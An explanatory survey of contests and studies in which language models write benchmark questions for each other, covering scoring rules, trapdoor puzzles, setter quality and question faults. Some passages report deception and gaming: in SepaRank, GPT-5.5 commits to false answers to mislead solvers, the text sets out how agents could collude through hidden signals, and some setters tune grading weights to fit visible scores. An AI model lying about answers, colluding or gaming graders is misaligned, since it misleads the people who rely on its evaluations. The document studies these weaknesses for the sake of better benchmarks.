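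Gould and colleagues want each agent to write questions that it can answer and its rivals can't, but their prompt rewards something different. It offers one point for writing a valid question and one for every question answered correctly. To maximize its points, an agent should write an easy question and answer it. Making rivals fail helps only if the agent's goal is to outscore them.

The Token Games has a harsher payoff. Two agents play 14 rounds and take turns as setter. The setter writes a puzzle in the form of a short Python function that returns true or false, and the solver has to find any input that makes it return true. For example, the function might check whether the square of a positive whole number is 1,522,756, in which case 1,234 is the solution. The setter also submits its own solution, and a program runs the function on both:

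- If the setter's solution fails, the solver gets a point.
- If the setter's solution works and the solver's fails, the setter gets a point.
- If both work, nobody gets a point.

The agent with more points wins the duel, and Henniger and Poesia calculate Elo ratings from the results of whole duels. Under these rules, solving a puzzle never earns a point and only stops the setter from earning one.

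Suppose the setter's solution works with probability a, and the opponent solves a working puzzle with probability s. The setter's expected gain over its opponent is

a(1 − s) − (1 − a)

A setter that posed only trivial puzzles would always break even, while a setter whose solutions work for 80% of its puzzles does so only if its opponent fails a quarter of that 80%.

The average agent would have done better by setting trivial puzzles. Across the tournament, the setter's own solution failed on 28.2% of puzzles, the opponent solved 55.6%, and 16.3% won the setter a point. Setters therefore lost an average of about 0.12 points per puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash lost about 0.40 points per puzzle, because its own solution failed 51.2% of the time and it beat its opponent 11.6% of the time.

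Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more cautious, and its own solution failed on under 5% of its puzzles. Opponents solved 82.0%, and it won a point on the other 13.3%. It finished sixth of 18, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash in fifteenth, although Gemini scores higher on Humanity's Last Exam (36.6% against 21.1%). The ratings therefore partly reflect how well an agent judges its own limits.

### Credit for difficult problems

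In MathDuels, each model writes 30 problems for all the other models to solve. For each problem, it first writes itself a prompt on how to make a hard problem in a given area of mathematics, then writes the problem and an answer, and finally makes the problem harder. The last step has the largest effect. When Xu and colleagues tested the four models that were strongest at writing problems, solvers got 5.1% of answers wrong on problems these models wrote in one step, 9.5% when the models wrote themselves a prompt first, and 25.0% when they also made the problems harder.

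A program compares each solver's answer with the author's. If any differ, GPT-5.4 looks at the problem and the solvers' reasoning. It rejects the problem if there is no unique, well-defined answer, and otherwise picks the correct answer from those submitted. It rejected 11 of the 570 problems.

Half of a model's final rating is its solver rating, which comes from the Rasch model, and half is its author rating, which is the average difficulty of its problems. A problem that every solver fails therefore raises its author's rating the most, even though it doesn't help distinguish between solvers.

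MathDuels is also lenient towards authors who get their own problems wrong. When the checking model rejects the author's answer but keeps the problem, the credit for that problem is capped at the average difficulty of the author's own problems that it answered correctly. If that average is 1,400, a problem with a difficulty of 2,000 and a wrong answer counts as 1,400. The same mistake in The Token Games would give the opponent a point, so writing hard problems is less risky in MathDuels. But the authors write all their problems before seeing any results, so only the instructions can encourage them to write harder ones.

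GPT-5.4 had the highest rating for solving questions, at 2,268 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2,214, but Gemini came first overall when question writing was also counted. Gemini's rating for writing questions was 1,624 to GPT-5.4's 1,473, and its overall rating was 1,919 to GPT-5.4's 1,870. The 95% confidence intervals of the overall ratings overlap widely, so the overall order could easily be due to chance.

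Xu and colleagues also argue that the contest gets harder as stronger models join. They report that 27.6% of the problems by the two newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were too hard for at least one of the three best older solvers, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems. It is plausible that the newest models write harder problems, but the exact figures are doubtful because the paper counts 275 problems by these two models, which at 30 each could have written only 60.

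### Private information and trapdoors

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, object that duels reward questions about private information. "What number am I thinking of?" would beat almost any opponent, but it doesn't test the opponent's ability. Requiring the setter to commit to an answer in advance doesn't help, because the setter can just write down its number.

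They also describe trapdoor questions, which are easy to make but hard to answer. For example, a setter can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors. The setter has the answer without solving anything, and anyone can check a solver's answer by multiplying. If the primes have hundreds of digits, no known method lets an ordinary computer find them from their product in a reasonable time.

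The Token Games rules out the simplest private questions, because the solver can read the code that checks its answer, including any secret number written in it. But the setter can include only the number's hash, the output of a function that is quick to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The solver then has to find an input with the same hash, so "what number am I thinking of?" becomes a valid puzzle that a program can check.

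The best setters favoured hashing and cryptography. Hashing appeared in 48.3% of GPT-5.4's puzzles, and cryptography in 50.7% of GPT-5.5's. Henniger and Poesia gave the puzzles to three separate models, which solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles and 94% of those about rearranging or adding digits. Not every hashing puzzle is a trapdoor, however, because a home-made hash may have a flaw that a good solver can find.

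As evidence that the puzzles are solvable, Henniger and Poesia report that 95% of the valid ones were solved, either by the opponent during the duel or by the setter when it solved them again without its notes. But that total includes all the easy puzzles. The opponent failed to solve only about 23% of the valid puzzles, so the 5% that neither agent solved make up more than a fifth of the puzzles that won a point. These may be trapdoors or just very hard. One could find out by giving the setter much more time to solve its own puzzles without notes, since extra time should help with a hard puzzle but hardly at all with a good trapdoor.

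SKATE is less exposed to this problem because solvers only have to run the code forwards, and the setter has to answer its own question too. The check in MathDuels would probably accept a factoring problem, because it has a unique answer that the checking model can verify by multiplying. Xu and colleagues found no sign that the models writing problems took advantage of this. Letting those models run code, which would help them build such problems, left the solvers' error rate about the same.

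### Rewarding disagreement among many solvers

Han and colleagues designed the SepaRank contest so that setters would gain nothing from private questions and no judge would be needed. In each round, every agent writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Five other agents each report the probability that the committed answer is "yes". The setter earns more when these probabilities differ more widely.

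According to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, the arxiviq newsletter's summary of the paper, the setter's reward is four times the variance of the solvers' reports. If three solvers report 1 and two report 0, the variance is 0.24 and the reward is 0.96. If all five report 0.5, or all five report 1, the reward is zero. As in the disagreement rule of Rubinstein and colleagues, a setter can earn a high reward even if its answer is wrong.

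SepaRank scores the solvers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. With y equal to 1 if the committed answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", a solver that reports p loses

(p − y)²

A report of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the committed answer is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no". A report of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 either way. Under this rule, a solver minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it assigns to "yes". If that probability is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.3.

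The argument about private questions then takes four steps:

1. A private question is equally unanswerable for weak and strong agents.
2. A calibrated agent is one whose stated probabilities match how often it turns out to be right, so on such a question it reports one half.
3. If all the solvers are calibrated, they all report one half.
4. The reports don't differ, so the setter earns nothing.

A factoring question works the same way. If a setter asks whether the smaller prime factor of a huge number ends in 1, calibrated solvers that can't factor the number all report the same base rate, which doesn't have to be one half. The second step is an assumption about the solvers, though, and Han and colleagues apply it only to sufficiently capable ones. They assume that agents become better calibrated, or at least no worse, as they become more intelligent.

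A setter can still get a reward for a private question if a solver is confident and wrong. If four solvers report one half and the fifth reports 1 for no good reason, the setter's reward rises from 0 to 0.16. GPT-4o mini was such a solver. It favored the wrong answer 40% of the time while remaining confident, and its average loss was 0.388, so it would have done better to report one half every time.

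Another way to increase the spread is to combine many small questions into one whose answer is true only if every part is true. If one agent gets each part right 99% of the time and another 95% of the time, and errors on different parts are independent, their chances of getting all 50 parts right are 61% and 8%. Han and colleagues think this may be a legitimate way to make a question harder, but they did not see any agents do it.

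Rewarding spread could also encourage setters to keep separating the weakest agents from the rest. SepaRank is therefore more likely to choose higher-scoring agents as solvers in later rounds. Setters then have more to gain from questions on which the leading agents disagree.

### False committed answers

In one version of SepaRank, the question is a short Python program that returns 0 or 1, and the setter commits to one of those values as the answer. Solvers can't run the program. SepaRank scores them against the setter's commitment, not against what the program returns. A setter can therefore write a program that returns 1 but commit to 0, and a solver that correctly reports 1 gets the worst possible score.

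The setters' commitments matched the program's output 87% of the time, but those that didn't match were associated with 2.4 times as much reward. According to arxiviq, GPT-5.5, which finished first, made false commitments 41% of the time. It used one trick both honestly and dishonestly. In Python, the value NaN ("not a number") isn't equal to itself, but a list containing it can be equal to itself. A program that compares such a list with itself therefore returns 1, which most people wouldn't expect. GPT-5.5 committed to the correct output, 1, in one game and to 0 in another.

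Han and colleagues suggest that false commitments may divide solvers that take the program at face value from solvers that expect a lie. The argument about private questions should cover this case, since whether the setter will lie is private information. Suppose all five solvers can work out that a program returns 1, and know that setters commit to the true output 87% of the time. If they are calibrated, they should all report 0.87, and the setter should earn nothing. To the extent that lying produced the spread, the calibration assumption failed because the solvers did not share a well-founded estimate of how often setters lie.

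The scoring gives them little reason to form one. Against the field as a whole, a solver that always trusts the program has an expected loss of 0.13, and reporting 0.87 instead of 1 only reduces it to 0.113. Hedging helps much more against GPT-5.5, where reporting 0.59 instead of 1 reduces the expected loss from 0.41 to 0.24. But in the main games, solvers weren't told who had written the question.

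In an additional experiment, Han and colleagues told the solvers who the setter was and asked them to reason before answering. One setter had asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no" as the answer. Qwen 3.7 Max identified this setter as unpredictable and reported a probability of one half, as the theory prescribes. Such cases suggest that some models can learn to hedge when told who the setter is, although a few examples don't show how often they do.

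The figure of 2.4 may also overstate how much a setter gains by lying. Solvers report their probabilities without seeing the commitment, so lying about the answer can't change the setter's reward on that question. A lie can only raise the setter's reward later, by making solvers suspicious to different degrees. A tricky program is more likely both to divide the solvers and to lead the setter to commit to the wrong answer by mistake, so some of the false commitments may have been honest mistakes on good questions. Separating these effects would require comparing true and false commitments for the same program.

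A lie does benefit the setter immediately, though. SepaRank adjusts every agent's reward and loss relative to the other agents', so a setter gains when its rivals lose points by trusting it. For questions about programs, a simple remedy is to run the program and score the solvers against its output. But then the contest once again needs a program to check the answers, and the remedy doesn't work for questions in ordinary language.

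Honest setters can also score poorly because of their coding style. Claude Opus 4.8 committed to the true output 97.5% of the time, but 92% of its programs contained comments, many of which explained the computation. The explanations made its questions easy, so it earned few points as a setter. By arxiviq's figures, it finished fifth despite having the third-lowest loss as a solver. Explaining code clearly is useful in most jobs, so a buyer may not want to penalize a model for it.

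### Agreement with other tests

Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels among 18 models for about $2,400. Each pair played six times, with each model going first in three. Across 14 models, the Elo ratings had a rank correlation (rho) of 0.69 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam (95% confidence interval about 0.25 to 0.89). Across 13 models, the correlation with ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, was 0.84 (about 0.54 to 0.95). Both intervals are calculated with a standard approximation.

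Han and colleagues ran ten 20-round games with 11 models for each of two versions, one with programs and one with questions in ordinary language. SepaRank scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' average scores on a group of existing benchmarks. The same approximation gives an interval of about 0.78 to 0.98. For GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics, the correlation was 0.61, with an interval from almost zero to 0.89. The researchers warn that their own intervals are wide. They also ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which they suspect hurt Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in particular.

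Both pools mix leading models with much weaker ones, such as GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. That range of ability alone produces a fairly high correlation, even if a contest misranks the leading models.

The order at the top depends on the contest. In The Token Games, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.5 by about 300 Elo points, which corresponds to an 85% chance of winning a duel. The two kept this order at the top in 97% of resampled tournaments. In SepaRank's program games, GPT-5.5 was clearly ahead of GPT-5.4 (p = 0.008). In its language games, arxiviq reports no significant difference between them (p = 0.76).

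The two models solved almost all the valid puzzles they faced in The Token Games (98.9% and 97.6%), but GPT-5.4 won 60.4% of its turns as setter and GPT-5.5 won 38.2%. Henniger and Poesia found that a rating based only on setting would rank the 18 models almost exactly as the full Elo rating does. The contest therefore separates the best agents clearly, but mostly by how well they write puzzles. Someone who needs an agent to solve problems might prefer GPT-5.5, which scores higher than GPT-5.4 on four of the five benchmarks in the comparison.

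SKATE's results come from only six models, all released in 2024 or 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 was far ahead, and some of the others were hard to tell apart. The most useful result is that questions written by weaker models separated two stronger ones. Gould and colleagues had the four weaker models write questions for each other, then gave the same questions to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. The ranking barely changed when the two stronger models later added questions of their own.

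A setter can write questions that it can't reliably answer itself, because the sandbox supplies the answer. One of the four setters, Claude Haiku 3.5, couldn't reliably answer any of the questions it wrote. The experiment tested only one pair of stronger models, and the gap between them was large, so it doesn't show that weak setters could separate two leading agents of nearly equal ability.

### Choosing between the designs

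The table compares what each contest needs to decide the right answer and what it would take to add one agent to the published experiment.

| Contest | How it decides the right answer | Work to add one agent |
|---|---|---|
| SKATE | A program runs the code | The new agent answers up to 300 existing questions, each many times |
| The Token Games | A program runs the puzzle on the answer | 108 new duels, or about $280 at the average price |
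| MathDuels | A program compares answers, and a strong model settles disagreements | About 1,130 attempts at problems, half of them by the new agent |
| SepaRank | The setter's commitment | New games for the whole field |

SKATE is the easiest to extend, because a new agent can answer the old questions without setting any. But its code questions are useless for agents that can run code, as Gould and colleagues acknowledge. The Token Games could cost less than the figure in the table. Rankings from three separate tournaments correlated with each other at a rho of 0.95, so playing each pairing once in each order would usually be enough, which would cut the cost of adding a new agent to about $94. Henniger and Poesia also expect that later versions won't need duels between all pairs.

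SepaRank is the hardest to extend because each score is relative to the other agents in the same round. Han and colleagues suggest an alternative in which two setters compete to divide the same group of solvers, and the winner takes rating points from the loser. A new agent could then join without a complete rerun.

SepaRank's advantage is that it can use questions no program can check. Han and colleagues argue that any contest limited to mathematics or code leaves out much of what matters, and that a model acting as judge would have to be at least as capable as the contestants. MathDuels already comes close to this limit, because GPT-5.4 settles its disputes and is also its best solver. But SepaRank's openness also lets in questions that have little to do with reasoning. Some agents asked whether the solver's own player name was on a list, so the correct answer depended on the solver. Agents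 also reused questions that had worked. Arxiviq reports that the share of duplicates in the language games rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

None of the payoffs prevents collusion. In The Token Games, an agent can give a partner points by submitting wrong solutions to its own puzzles, though with 18 agents this affects only one in 17 of the partner's duels. In MathDuels, an agent can deliberately fail a partner's problems to raise their difficulty, but this lowers its own solver rating. In SepaRank, both partners can gain. For example, the setter could use a variable name to signal to its partner which answer it committed to. If the other four solvers report one half on a private question, the partner can report 1 and lose nothing, and the setter earns 0.16 instead of zero.

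Henniger and Poesia checked for one sign of such help and found that models were no better at solving puzzles written by their own developer's models than puzzles written by others. This is some evidence against accidental hints, but it doesn't rule out deliberate signals. Hiding who wrote each question wouldn't stop a signal in the question itself. A builder could have an unrelated model reword the questions, or exclude results between agents from the same developer and see whether the ranking changes.

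The contests also differ in how useful their results are for building a small test set. The Token Games produced 12,852 puzzles, but only one opponent attempted each puzzle in the duels. That is enough for Elo ratings, but it leaves almost every cell of the response matrix empty. In MathDuels, all 18 other models attempted each of the 559 valid problems, which gives 10,062 results. About 340 of the problems were missed by at least one solver, and a builder can choose a smaller set from these with the same methods as for any existing benchmark.

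## Choosing a model to act as setter

In a contest, the setters come from the agents that enter, but someone building a test with a single setter has to choose one. Most leaderboards only measure how well models answer questions. In 2026, several groups began testing how well models write questions.

### Writing valid questions that separate agents

In *BenchBench*, Yandan Zheng and colleagues compared six models as setters. (This project is separate from the blogger's contest of the same name described below.) The researchers first summarised the topics and typical terms of four existing benchmarks, which cover computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe or want). The setters wrote new items from these summaries, with quotas for topic, difficulty and answer format. There were nine variants, some in Chinese or with images,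 and 16,669 items in all. Ten models then answered the items, except those on computer science in English, which twelve models answered.

The researchers counted an item as broken if it failed a format check or if a model judged that it was unclear or had a wrong answer key. They measured discrimination by the correlation between solving an item and doing well on the other items, which runs from −1 to 1. The last column of the table shows how often the answering models were right.

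| Setter | Broken items | Average discrimination | Items with negative discrimination | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 81% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Next | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 81% |

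GPT-5 mini did best on validity and discrimination. All six setters wrote fairly easy items, although about a quarter of the items were meant to target models' weaknesses.

Setters with more broken items tended to have lower discrimination (a correlation of −0.62). Zheng and colleagues suggest that many items that seem hard are ambiguous or wrong. That is plausible, but the correlation comes from only six setters and depends heavily on GPT-5 mini. Without GPT-5 mini, the figures in the table give a correlation of only −0.15.

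The order of the setters also changed with the subject. Qwen3-Next came last overall but first for computer science in Chinese, with a discrimination of 0.434 and 5% broken items. Llama 4 Maverick came second overall but last on that variant, where 24% of its items were broken. The new items also varied sharply between variants in how well they reproduced a reference ranking of the answering models. A setter's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do in a particular subject.

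### Building a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark

In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave setters a harder job. Each had 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks that would rank models in the same order as an expensive benchmark. The reference benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (500 software repair tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks).

The setter could see seven models' scores and records of their attempts, and could run its drafts on those models. It also wrote the program that graded the answers. After each round, it received feedback on how well its ranking of the models matched the reference ranking, and could revise both the tasks and the grading. After it submitted its test, the researchers collected fresh answers from the seven visible models and from three held-out models.

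Their main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that the new test ranks in the same order as the reference. A tie on the new test counts as a mistake. They also report Spearman's rho and the spread, which is the standard deviation of the models' scores on the new test divided by their standard deviation on the reference. A spread of 1 means the scores are equally spread out on both tests.

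| Setter | Terminal-Bench: pairs right | rho | Spread | SWE-bench: pairs right | rho | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 0.47 | 0.64 | 60% | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | −0.06 | 0.06 | 62% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 0.30 | 0.88 | 40% | −0.19 | 3.91 |
| GLM-5.2 | 49% | 0.04 | 0.26 | 57% | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44% | −0.18 | 0.12 | 43% | 0.14 | 0.43 |

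Together, the ten tests ordered 232 of 435 pairs (53%) correctly, compared with about 50% for random orderings. Claude Opus 4.7's best result was 31 of 45 pairs. A random ordering of ten models does at least that well about 8% of the time, so one such result in ten attempts is unsurprising.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the ability to build benchmarks is closely related to coding and research ability, because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had the best results. The evidence is weak, since each setter had one run per benchmark and GPT-5.4 got fewer than half of the Terminal-Bench pairs right.

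Results during drafting predicted final results poorly. On SWE-bench, GLM-5.2 adjusted the weights in its grading program until the program ordered 75% of the visible pairs correctly, but the submitted test ordered only 55% correctly when the same seven models gave fresh answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's test ordered 70% of the visible pairs correctly, but only three of the 22 pairs that included a held-out model. One or two misplaced models can cause a drop this large, because a held-out model placed at the wrong end of the ranking can be in the wrong order with all seven visible models.

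The researchers also measured how far each model's score on the new test was from its reference score. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the smallest average error on SWE-bench, 3 percentage points, but ranked most pairs of models incorrectly. When the real scores are close together, a test that gives every model roughly the average score has a small error but is almost useless for telling which model is better.

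*EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) let setters build a test by selecting existing tasks, writing new ones, or combining the two. Each setter had three hours, $100 for its own computing and $100 for trial runs, and had to submit at least 100 questions covering coding, office work and reasoning. The researchers ran each finished test on 13 models and compared the results with 14 established benchmarks. The setters had access to only four of the models and to the scores from only six of the benchmarks.

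Grok 4.7's test did best. It ordered 74.9% of pairs the same way the benchmarks did, with ties counting as half right. Kimi K3's test was almost as good, at 74.6%. No test could have exceeded about 91%, because the benchmarks order some pairs differently from each other.

For comparison, the researchers drew 120 tasks at random from 16 public sources, with 40 tasks in each field. This test got 68.3% of pairs right. Only four of the eight setters that completed the assessment did better on the same models. Setters had a clearer advantage at reproducing the benchmarks' actual scores. On a scale where 100 means identical scores, GPT-6 Astra's test got 22.8 and the random tasks got 13.1, though neither reproduced the scores closely.

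These setters may look more successful than those in the study by Zhu and colleagues partly because the models were easier to rank. The models ranged from GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 4 31B to GPT-6 Astra, and even random tasks put more than two thirds of pairs in the right order. The setters could also reuse public tasks instead of writing all their own. Each setter again had only one run, so small differences between them could be luck.

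Grok 4.7's test also had the lowest recorded running cost. In trial runs, models used up their answer limit on its hard questions before producing a visible answer, so Grok 4.7 switched to short questions that a program could grade. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a similar number of questions but kept longer professional tasks that needed a model to grade them, and its test cost much more to run.

### How setters fail

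The most direct and least formal test of whether a model can write hard, solvable questions is in *Introducing BenchBench*, a May 2026 blog post by Rohit Krishnan on Strange Loop Canon. Krishnan gave each model a report on existing benchmarks and asked it to devise a new one that leading models would fail but that was practically solvable. Models that failed at this task received feedback on what had gone wrong and tried again.

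According to Krishnan, only GPT-5.2 succeeded. Its benchmark, Reimbursement Forensics, gives the solver packets of travel expenses with complications such as voided receipts and duplicates. The solver has to work out the total reimbursement in cents, which is easy to check but takes careful work to find. Krishnan gives no scores and describes the project as being at an early stage, so his verdicts are best read as informed impressions.

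Many of the other models' questions were too easy. Claude Opus wrote clean, readable contest-style problems, but strong solvers handled them well. GPT-5.4 invented plausible policies and organisations, but its tasks often turned into checklists. Krishnan thinks the models can't identify their own strengths. A setter also has to estimate the abilities of other models, including those released after its training data was collected.

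Feedback from solvers can correct this, but harder questions don't necessarily produce a better ranking. Kimi K3 added difficult coding problems after models got nearly everything right in its trial runs. When Zhang and colleagues removed those problems from the finished test, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose slightly.

Other models in Krishnan's contest wrote puzzles that nobody could solve, despite his instructions. Some of GPT-5.5's tasks depended too much on exact output formats or hidden labels, so a solver could understand the task and still fail by misnaming a field. GPT-5.5 was the second-best setter of 18 in Henniger and Poesia's contest, where solvers can read the program that checks their answers. Stating the format openly may therefore make a model with this weakness much more useful.

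A setter that writes good questions can still spoil the test in other ways. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Fable 5's test was so expensive that the budget ran out before all 13 models had finished. Many answers to GPT-6 Astra's spreadsheet tasks hit the length limit, so those tasks partly measured whether a model could finish within it. Grok 4.7 searched for weights that matched the visible models' scores, then gave almost all the weight in office work to six of its 20 questions. Equal weights would have reproduced the benchmarks' scores better in coding and office work, and the whole test would have ordered almost the same number of pairs correctly.

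### Whether strong solvers make strong setters

Krishnan concludes that creating and solving benchmarks are different abilities. In his contest, GPT-5.4 was best at solving the other models' benchmarks, but GPT-5.2 wrote the only successful one. Gemini 3.5 Flash was a better setter than Claude Opus 4.6 but a worse solver. *League of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar split among eight models on programming tasks. One model, o3-mini, did well on other models' questions but wrote some of the easiest ones.

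The results of Henniger and Poesia suggest the opposite. The share of turns that a model wins as setter has a rank correlation of up to 0.90 with its score on a reasoning benchmark (ARC-AGI-2). In their figures for 18 models, the share of turns won as setter also has a rank correlation of about 0.81 with the share of valid puzzles solved.

The studies reward different things, however.

| Study | What counts as good setting | Relation to solving |
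|---|---|---|
| *BenchBench* | High discrimination, few broken items and few with negative discrimination | rho of 0.37 |
| Henniger and Poesia | The setter's own solution works and its opponent fails | rho of about 0.81 |
| Xu and colleagues | High average difficulty | The best solver and the best setter are different models |
| *League of LLMs* | Low scores by the other models | One strong solver writes easy questions |
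| Strange Loop Canon | Leading models fail a solvable benchmark | The best solver doesn't write the winning benchmark |

Henniger and Poesia's measure of how well a model sets problems partly reflects how well it solves them. *BenchBench* gives setters no credit for difficulty alone. *League of LLMs* scores them only on difficulty, so a question with a wrong answer key could make its setter look good.

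A model's rank as a setter can depend heavily on how a benchmark treats setters that get their own problems wrong. *MathDuels*, which is lenient towards them, counts Gemini 3 Flash among its four strongest setters. *The Token Games*, which has harsher rules, ranks it eleventh of 18. A builder who relies on the setter's answer key should avoid such a model, but one who has another reliable way to find the right answer might still want it.

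The correlation between solving and setting depends at least as much on the range of models as on the scoring. Weak models raise it. GPT-4o, for example, solved 21% of the valid puzzles it faced in The Token Games and won 0.1% of its turns as setter. The correlation falls from 0.81 to about 0.31 when only the ten best solvers are included. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are still first and second in both roles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is eighth as a solver and third as a setter.

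That is close to the 0.37 in *BenchBench*, but neither number is precise. Only six models acted as both setter and solver throughout *BenchBench*, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 0.9, which is compatible with almost any relationship between the two abilities. The evidence does justify ruling out very weak solvers as setters for work like that in The Token Games, but among strong models, a high solving score is not a good enough reason to choose one as setter.

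Some models do well as setters under different rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems in *MathDuels*, and other models solved 62.9% of them on average. Krishnan found Gemini's tasks the most creative in his contest and reports that they separated solvers, although some were brittle or too much like puzzles. GPT-5.2, which won his contest, was also one of the four strongest setters in *MathDuels*.

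### How AI-written problems differ from experts' problems

One way to judge a setter is to ask an expert to read its questions. In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) tested whether people with some training could tell GPT-5's game-theory problems from those of instructors at five leading American universities. They took 90 problems by instructors and 90 that GPT-5 wrote with each of two prompts, and a model then rewrote all of them in the same style. The 67 evaluators were 35 economics doctoral students and 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in game theory. Each judged 40 problems and earned 50 cents for every correct guess.

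The evaluators were right 50.9% of the time, and their individual results looked like guessing. Golub and colleagues report that the 2,680 judgments together still show a difference (p = 0.014). That p-value probably overstates the evidence because they compared the evaluators' accuracy with that of random labels, which matched only 48.8% of judgments on average. With equal numbers of human and AI labels, the average would have been 50%. By a simple binomial calculation, guessing gives 50.9% or more about 18% of the time.

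A statistical classifier provides stronger evidence. Using nine features, such as the number of words and equations, it identified the source of 67% to 70% of new problems. The most consistent clue was the ratio of solution length to problem length, which averaged 2.27 for instructors' problems and 1.96 for problems GPT-5 wrote from a short prompt. The same model wrote all the solutions, so the difference came from what the problems required.

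The longer prompt gave detailed advice on writing good problems and told GPT-5 to make them pass as human-written. It reduced the ratio further, to 1.66. So a more elaborate prompt can make a setter's questions less like the experts' without anyone noticing on a quick read.

Golub and colleagues stress that they measured whether the two kinds of problem differ, not which is better, so this doesn't mean GPT-5's problems were worse. Their evaluators did no better than guessing when they saw only the problems, and slightly better when they also saw the solutions and felt fairly confident. Anyone reviewing a setter's work should therefore read the solutions too.

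Some of the hard problems in *MathDuels* were also short to state but took a lot of reasoning to solve. A two-sentence problem by GPT-5.2, about colouring the corners of a 12-sided figure, had a solve rate of 58%. A topology problem by the same model had a solve rate of 89%, although it needed much more advanced mathematics. The wording of the topology problem showed which methods to use, while solvers of the colouring problem had to find the right approach themselves. Weaker setters tended to use textbook templates that only test whether the solver can carry out a known method.

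### Trying out a setter

Published rankings are no substitute for a trial in the intended subject and item format. The trial should compare reasoning settings as well as models. In The Token Games, GPT-5.5 won 38.2% of its turns as setter at its highest reasoning setting and 9.5% at a low one. The share of valid puzzles it solved fell much less, from 97.6% to 89.3%. The money saved by running the setter at a low setting may therefore not be worth the loss in performance, particularly as a small test needs few questions.

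In a fair trial, each setter gets the same instructions, source material and budget, and the same agents answer all the questions. Some of those agents should be as strong as the ones the finished test will compare. As an invented example, suppose two setters each write 100 questions, with the results below.

| Result | Setter A | Setter B |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent solves it | 70 | 40 |
| Sound, and some agents solve it | 25 | 40 |
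| Sound, but no agent solves it | 1 | 5 |
| Broken | 4 | 15 |

Setter A may be the better choice, even though B writes more useful items per hundred. The builder can discard unread any item that every agent solves, which leaves 30 items to check for A and 60 for B. If each check costs $10, checking costs $12 per useful item with A and $15 with B. When writing items is nearly free, a setter that produces many easy items can be cheaper to use than one that produces many broken ones. It is also safer, because a reviewer will miss some broken items.

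The trial has to be large enough to show such differences. Under the usual formula for comparing two rates, a trial needs about 110 items from each setter to distinguish a broken rate of 3.5% from one of 14.1%, the best and worst overall rates in *BenchBench*. A trial with 20 items from each could easily miss the difference.

Rankings are even harder to compare. In a trial with ten agents, a random ordering puts at least 60% of the pairs in the right order about one time in four. A builder with so few agents will usually learn more from the quality of individual items than from agreement with a reference ranking. If ranking agreement is the goal, the final comparison should use fresh answers and agents that the setter has not seen.

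The trial should also include a test of the same length made of randomly chosen public questions. A setter that can't produce a better test than this one isn't worth using unless the builder needs unpublished questions or a subject that no public test covers. Each setter should have at least two separate runs, since one good test may be luck.

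## Checking that each question is sound

Even the best setter in *BenchBench* wrote some broken items. Builders discard easy items but keep most of the broken ones, because agents rarely get those right. A few broken items are therefore a bigger problem than they might be if the builder kept every draft.

### Kinds of fault

The table shows several ways a question can be unsound. Most of the examples come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), for which experts read suspicious questions from nine benchmarks. The question about Georgia comes from *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024).

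| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | According to a medical answer key, blood lactate falls during intense exercise |
| More than one right answer | "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi |
| Missing information | A medical question refers to a photograph that isn't in the test |
| No solution | A passage has seven nouns, but a scanning error turned the option "7 nouns" into "3 nouns" |
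| Scorer rejects correct work | The scorer accepts "$7" but not "$7.00" |
| Scorer accepts wrong work | The tests for a program check only part of the requested feature |

Scoring faults are easy to miss because the question and the answer key can both be correct, so a reviewer has to read the rejected answers to notice them. Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as scored by one public leaderboard. About 30 were faulty, about 28 of them because of the scoring. The scoring program took the last number in an answer as the final result, and it didn't treat "15.0" as equal to "15".

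### Hard items and unfair items

In *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, Wu describes a task that was both hard and unfair. Agents had to model photosynthesis in a leaf together with the opening of its pores. Plant scientists use several equations and constants for this, but the scorer accepted results from only one family of models, which the instructions didn't name. When Wu's coding agent tried other defensible choices, some failed badly.

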